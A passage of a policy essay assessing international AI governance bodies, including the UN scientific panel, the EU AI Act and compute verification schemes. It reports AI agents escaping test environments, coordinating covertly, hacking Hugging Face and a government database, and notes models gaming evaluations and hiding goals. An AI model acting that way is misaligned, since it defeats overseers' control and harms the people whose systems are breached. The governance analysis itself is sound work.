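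The OECD influenced the wording of the EU's law, but the EU would have passed the law without it. EU countries also influenced the OECD, because most of them are members and helped to revise the definition. Agreement was relatively easy because a shared definition requires governments to give up very little and spares companies from working with several.

A borrowed definition can bring problems with it. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, argues that each revision of the definition from 2019 to 2026 made the people who design AI systems less visible. He worries that policies based on the UN panel's version will make it harder to hold those people responsible. He may be giving the panel's one-sentence definition too much weight, since its report elsewhere names design and deployment decisions as the main causes of some harms.

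### The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report has had less visible influence on law. Governments at a November 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, England, agreed to commission it. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, leads it, and about 30 countries nominated advisers, as did the EU, the OECD and the UN. The United States backed the first full edition, published in January 2025, but not the second, published in February 2026.

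The report reviews evidence about risks and recommends no policies, so a government can cite it but will find little in it to implement. A group of experts appointed by California's governor drew on it in a June 2025 report on the most advanced AI models. That September the state passed a law requiring large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and the law's opening findings mention the expert group. The climate panel's figures reached British law in a similar way, through a national committee. However, the governor had appointed the group after vetoing a stricter bill, so California would probably have passed some law on the subject anyway.

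In the EU, the Safety Report's influence is harder to separate from that of the people involved. Bengio also chaired one of the groups that drafted the EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI. The code asks developers to assess risks such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The Safety Report covers all of these, but so did several companies' own safety policies. Bengio's role seems to fit the pattern Haas described, in which members of an expert network move into official posts where they help write the rules.

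### A UN panel whose text no government approves

The new UN body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, must review existing research in an annual report and can publish shorter thematic briefs in between. Its mandate covers only non-military uses, and its reports are meant to be relevant to policy without prescribing it. Members serve in a personal capacity, and neither governments nor UN officials approve the findings, according to the United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). Bengio co-chairs the panel with the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa.

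The General Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2. China, Russia and many American allies voted in favour, the United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. Two of the members are nonetheless American, and two are Chinese.

The United Nations' panel first met in March 2026 and published the *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* on 1 July. The report describes an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers need evidence to act, but by the time they have it, it may be too late. It also warns that science cannot guarantee that AI agents, which plan and act with little supervision, will follow their instructions. Panel members broadly agreed with the report but did not have to endorse every point.

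Five days later governments met in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and more than 30 panel members were due to attend, according to the United Nations (2026). Governments heard the findings but did not have to act on them, because the 2025 resolution provides only for a summary by the meeting's co-chairs. Delegates also had very little time to absorb the report, a problem Provost found throughout the climate panel's history. The dialogue's clearest achievement may have been attendance, since by Guterres's count 111 of the participating countries had never taken part in an international discussion on AI.

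### How AI compares on the six conditions

The ratings below use the same conditions as for the older bodies and are just as debatable:

| Condition | AI at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Binding decision | Not at the UN, partly in the EU |
| Requested | Yes |
| Affordable remedy | For testing and reporting, but not for slowing down |
| Checkable evidence | Mostly only for released models |
| Fair procedure | Widely accepted, but the United States objects |
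| Major powers | China partly, the United States no |

Whether governments asked for the advice is the easiest condition to judge, because they created the panel themselves. Interest in AI has also grown quickly. Speakers raised it in 128 of 194 statements in the General Assembly's debate in September 2026, up from five four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). But no decision at the UN depends on the panel's answers yet.

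### No binding decision at the UN

The Geneva dialogue is an even weaker link than the global stocktake, because the countries that attend it have no pledges to update. Governments are due to review the Global Digital Compact in the General Assembly session that starts in September 2027, but the compact does not bind them.

The EU's AI Act is a more promising route. It requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents. The Commission can fine them up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, under powers scheduled to begin in August 2026. The Act presumes that a model poses such risks if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and the Commission can change this threshold as the technology develops. A finding by the UN panel could be a good reason to do so.

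However, the Act does not require the Commission to consult the UN panel. It created a separate panel of independent experts, whose alerts can lead the Commission to investigate a model or place it under the stricter rules. If international advice reaches EU law, it will probably be because these experts find it persuasive, which would give them most of the practical authority.

### Who can check the evidence

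In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environments, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The UN panel published a brief on the incident on 21 September. The panel could review public information, but it has no power to demand a company's records. Two days later, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics. A headline in The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) indicates that Australia learned of the breach only months after it happened.

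Governments and researchers can test a model once a company releases it. The UN panel's second brief, in November, encourages countries to do this in their own languages, since models can be less safe in languages that developers have neglected. This testing does not cover models that companies run but have not released, including the agents in the July incident. The preliminary report also warns that leading models are getting better at recognising when someone is testing them and can produce misleading results, a problem that seismologists did not face when measuring earthquakes.

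Rival states would have an even harder time checking each other. Unlike a nuclear test, training an AI model produces no signal that other countries can record. It does require a very large number of specialised chips. Suppose a chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second. Reaching the EU's threshold would take:

10²⁵ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹⁰ chip-seconds, or about 290,000 chip-days

That is 10,000 chips running for about a month, which is hard to do in a basement.

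The computer scientist Yonadav Shavit (2023) worked out how inspectors could use this in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* His scheme has four main steps:

1. Each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the model it is training.
2. The developer keeps a record of how it trained the model, including the data it used.
3. Inspectors take a random sample of chips and repeat small parts of the training to check that the snapshots match the record.
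4. Governments track chip sales, so that nobody can build up a secret stock.

A fairly small sample can be enough. If a forbidden project uses a share *p* of all known chips and inspectors check *n* of them at random, then:

chance of finding it = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* at 1 per cent and *n* at 300, the chance is about 95 per cent. The result depends on the fourth step, because inspectors cannot sample chips they do not know about. The scheme would show how much training took place and under what rules, but not whether the resulting model is dangerous. It would not have stopped the July incident, which happened during testing.

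This work is roughly where seismology was in 1958. The theory looks workable, but nobody has run anything like the test-ban experts' three worldwide trials. A group on AI with a task as narrow as theirs could agree on how to count chips or classify incidents without requiring any government to accept a limit.

### Whether companies have a reason to help

The heads of the leading AI companies have asked for more international cooperation than the US government wants. At a Security Council meeting on 23 September, Sam Altman of OpenAI called for common standards for measuring capabilities and for fast reporting of incidents. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed evaluation and verification systems that would let states assess advanced AI for themselves, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Both companies could benefit, since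 common rules would also bind their competitors.

The industry is divided, however. Altman, Amodei and Elon Musk of SpaceX called for a slowdown that month, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta wanted to continue at full speed, according to the Dominican Republic Post's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight* (2026). Such disagreement might help an expert panel, as it did on the ozone technology panel.

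The prospect of further controls led CFC users to send their best engineers. AI companies face much less such pressure at home. In September President Trump hosted technology executives who agreed to follow a voluntary code on AI safety. If AI companies expect to avoid binding rules, they may put as little effort into an expert panel as the makers of methyl bromide did.

The UN panel is also not set up to use company experts in the way that the ozone panel did, and the ozone panel owed much of its success to them. Four of the UN panel's 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies, and most of the others are academics. Oweke, a researcher who previously negotiated on AI for a bloc of 134 developing countries, reports in *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments widely agreed to protect the panel from these companies' influence. Their caution is understandable,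 because some of the companies have been accused of suppressing their own employees' research.

A compromise would be to recruit more people from businesses that use AI or that AI could harm, such as banks, hospitals and security firms. These recruits would understand the technology and have no reason to defend its makers. The head of Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents had attacked, spoke to the Security Council alongside Altman and Amodei.

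### No cheap substitute

Companies that gave up CFCs could still make refrigerators, but nobody has found a substitute for advanced AI that offers the same benefits without the risk of losing control. According to the preliminary report, reliable methods for controlling highly autonomous systems are lacking.

Companies could adopt some partial remedies at some cost, but without giving up their main product. The panel's brief on the July incident identifies basic security practices that OpenAI had overlooked, and it points to incident reporting and independent scrutiny in aviation and medicine. The brief's more serious concern is that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and hide what they do. If so, better security will not be enough, and the remaining options are to invent new training methods or to slow down until they exist.

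Slowing down would also raise the question of national shares, which ended cooperation on mackerel. The preliminary report cites estimates that the United States has 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15 per cent. If both cut theirs by a tenth, they would have 67.5 and 13.5 per cent of the current total, and the American lead would still be five to one. China might see this as a way to make its disadvantage permanent. Limiting each country to 15 per cent of the current total would require no cuts from China but would remove four-fifths of American capacity. An expert panel can calculate the effects of either rule but cannot choose between them.

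A duty to report incidents or test models before release avoids this problem because it applies equally to everyone. Advice on these subjects is the most likely to be acceptable to both countries.

### Acceptance in Washington and Beijing

Governments disagreed about the UN panel's independence from the start. In Oweke's account, developing countries wanted some say in how it was run and a larger role in nominating its members, while rich countries firmly opposed any channel for government influence. Governments then passed a vague resolution without rules of procedure, so the panel's co-chairs, with up to three vice-chairs, have to write the rules, including those on conflicts of interest.

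Independence has made the panel fast. It published its first report within four months of its first meeting, and no group of governments can block its timetable as some have done on the climate panel. But no government has accepted the text, so any minister can dismiss the findings as the opinion of 40 people.

The current US government rejects global governance of AI as well as the panel's procedures. The previous administration joined the consensus on the Global Digital Compact in 2024, but by September 2025 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, was telling the UN that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI", as the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* reports. A year later he told the Security Council that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Trump called AI oversight a "globalist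 scheme", according to Roytburg's *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* (2026).

Besides disliking the UN, the administration wants other countries to adopt American technology and standards, and it thinks international bodies favour burdensome rules and are open to Chinese influence, as CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* explains. A better report would not change this reasoning. However, the administration has not ruled out all cooperation. In June 2026 Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, saw "potential benefits" in working with other countries on some security threats, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026).

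China supports a UN role and voted for the panel's members. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reports that President Xi Jinping urged safeguards for AI at the White House in September, while Trump resisted limits. This support has so far required fairly little of China, because American opposition means that nobody has asked it to accept inspections or limits. In the speeches that express this support, Chinese diplomats also condemn "digital hegemony" and technological barriers. Russia wants each country to decide on its own controls and says that international dialogue should be between governments and based on consensus, according to Xinhua.

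The two leading powers, the United States and China, do share an interest in communicating about AI incidents. After their September summit, they agreed to set up a channel for this and planned further talks for November, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). They did this directly, without the UN. Still, to discuss incidents, officials on both sides will need to agree on what counts as one. Bengio had asked the Security Council for a common definition days earlier.

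Military uses are the largest gap. The UN panel is not allowed to study them, and the General Assembly has dealt with them separately since December 2024, as the Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era* notes. A government that values AI mainly for military advantage could accept all the panel's findings and still refuse to slow down.

### Whether yearly reports are fast enough

None of the older bodies had to advise on a subject that changed this quickly. The preliminary report cites a study in which the length of software tasks that leading AI systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. Over the 12 months between two reports, that means growth by a factor of:

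2^(12/7) ≈ 3.3 to 2^(12/4) = 8

A report that was accurate when published could therefore describe systems with less than a third of the reach of those in use when the next report appears. The panel's first full report is not due until 2027.

The panel addresses this with thematic briefs. The first came out about two months after the July incident. Oweke points out that briefs get less scientific scrutiny than annual reports, and the panel released the first one as an unedited advance version. An error in a rushed brief could damage the panel's credibility while the panel is still building it.

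Speed may matter less than it seems if the panel looks for findings that last, as the climate panel's finding on cumulative carbon did. A list of what the best models can do is of little use six months later. A reliable test for whether a model hides its abilities could be useful for years, and regulators could write it into their rules.

### Reasons for optimism and for doubt

One reason for optimism is that companies in the United States and China make almost all of the leading general-purpose models, and a small number of countries control important inputs for AI chips. If the US government and a few companies changed position, it could matter as much for AI as it did for CFCs when the US government and DuPont changed theirs. American policy on the UN panel has already reversed once since 2024 and could reverse again.

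Countries that buy AI also have some power over those that make it. French President Emmanuel Macron has argued that companies should have to accept the principles of the Paris Call, a declaration on AI security he sponsored, to enter markets. His proposal resembles the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions. The EU already sets conditions for selling AI in its market. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, wants buyers to have the right to cut off a model in an emergency. A small country could not insist on this alone, but a large group of buyers might be able to.

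The incidents of 2026 could also make a theoretical danger visible, as the ozone hole did. They may already have helped produce the agreement on incidents between the United States and China. But they also provide some of the best evidence for doubt. Two months after the attack on Hugging Face and two days after the panel's brief, Kratsios told the Security Council that rapid progress was no reason to pause.

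Commercial interests are also less favorable to regulation than they were for CFCs. CFCs were a minor product for DuPont, but advanced models are nearly the whole business of OpenAI and Anthropic, and both the American and Chinese governments see them as a source of national power. In Sprinz and Vaahtoranta's terms, a country that is highly vulnerable to AI but would also lose a lot by restricting it should be an "intermediate" at best. Countries with no advanced developers have the least to lose from strict rules, but they have little control over developers elsewhere.

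These conditions seem less likely to hold for limits on building more capable AI than for shared definitions, tests and incident reports, which are less burdensome and do not require anyone to divide up a total limit. The closest parallel is probably the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which has a working monitoring network but is not in force.

### The call for a framework within a year

Guterres made his most ambitious proposal about a month before the end of his term. On 23 November 2026, at a summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, he asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks "within the next year", with independent and credible oversight. The framework would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency and independent evaluation of advanced models.

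The proposal is more modest than it sounds. Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) reports that Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technology, had described it three days earlier as something countries could use to build their own safety systems, "not a treaty" and not regulation. The organisers had not planned a negotiated outcome. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that the summit's call to action mainly urged governments and companies to invest in AI capacity in poorer countries.

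The next day Guterres told the Security Council that the UN panel would give all countries the same evidence, the dialogue would give them all a voice, and governments should use both to agree on common baselines for advanced AI and ways to verify risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). If governments did this, the panel would have something close to the link it lacks.

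Major states have responded cautiously or not at all. At the same meeting, China's ambassador, Fu Cong, said technology should be governed mainly through the UN, but Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026) does not record him endorsing the framework or its deadline. The United States was expected to send a senior diplomat to Bridgetown and does not appear to have changed its position since. Support for stronger controls comes mainly from elsewhere. By late November, 32 states and the European Commission had signed a separate call by Norway and Finland to control the most advanced models.

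A year is enough time to write a non-binding framework, since governments negotiated the Global Digital Compact in about nine months. The General Assembly could also adopt one over American objections, which did not stop it from appointing the UN panel's members. But the framework would then begin without the United States, which has three-quarters of the computing power it is meant to cover.
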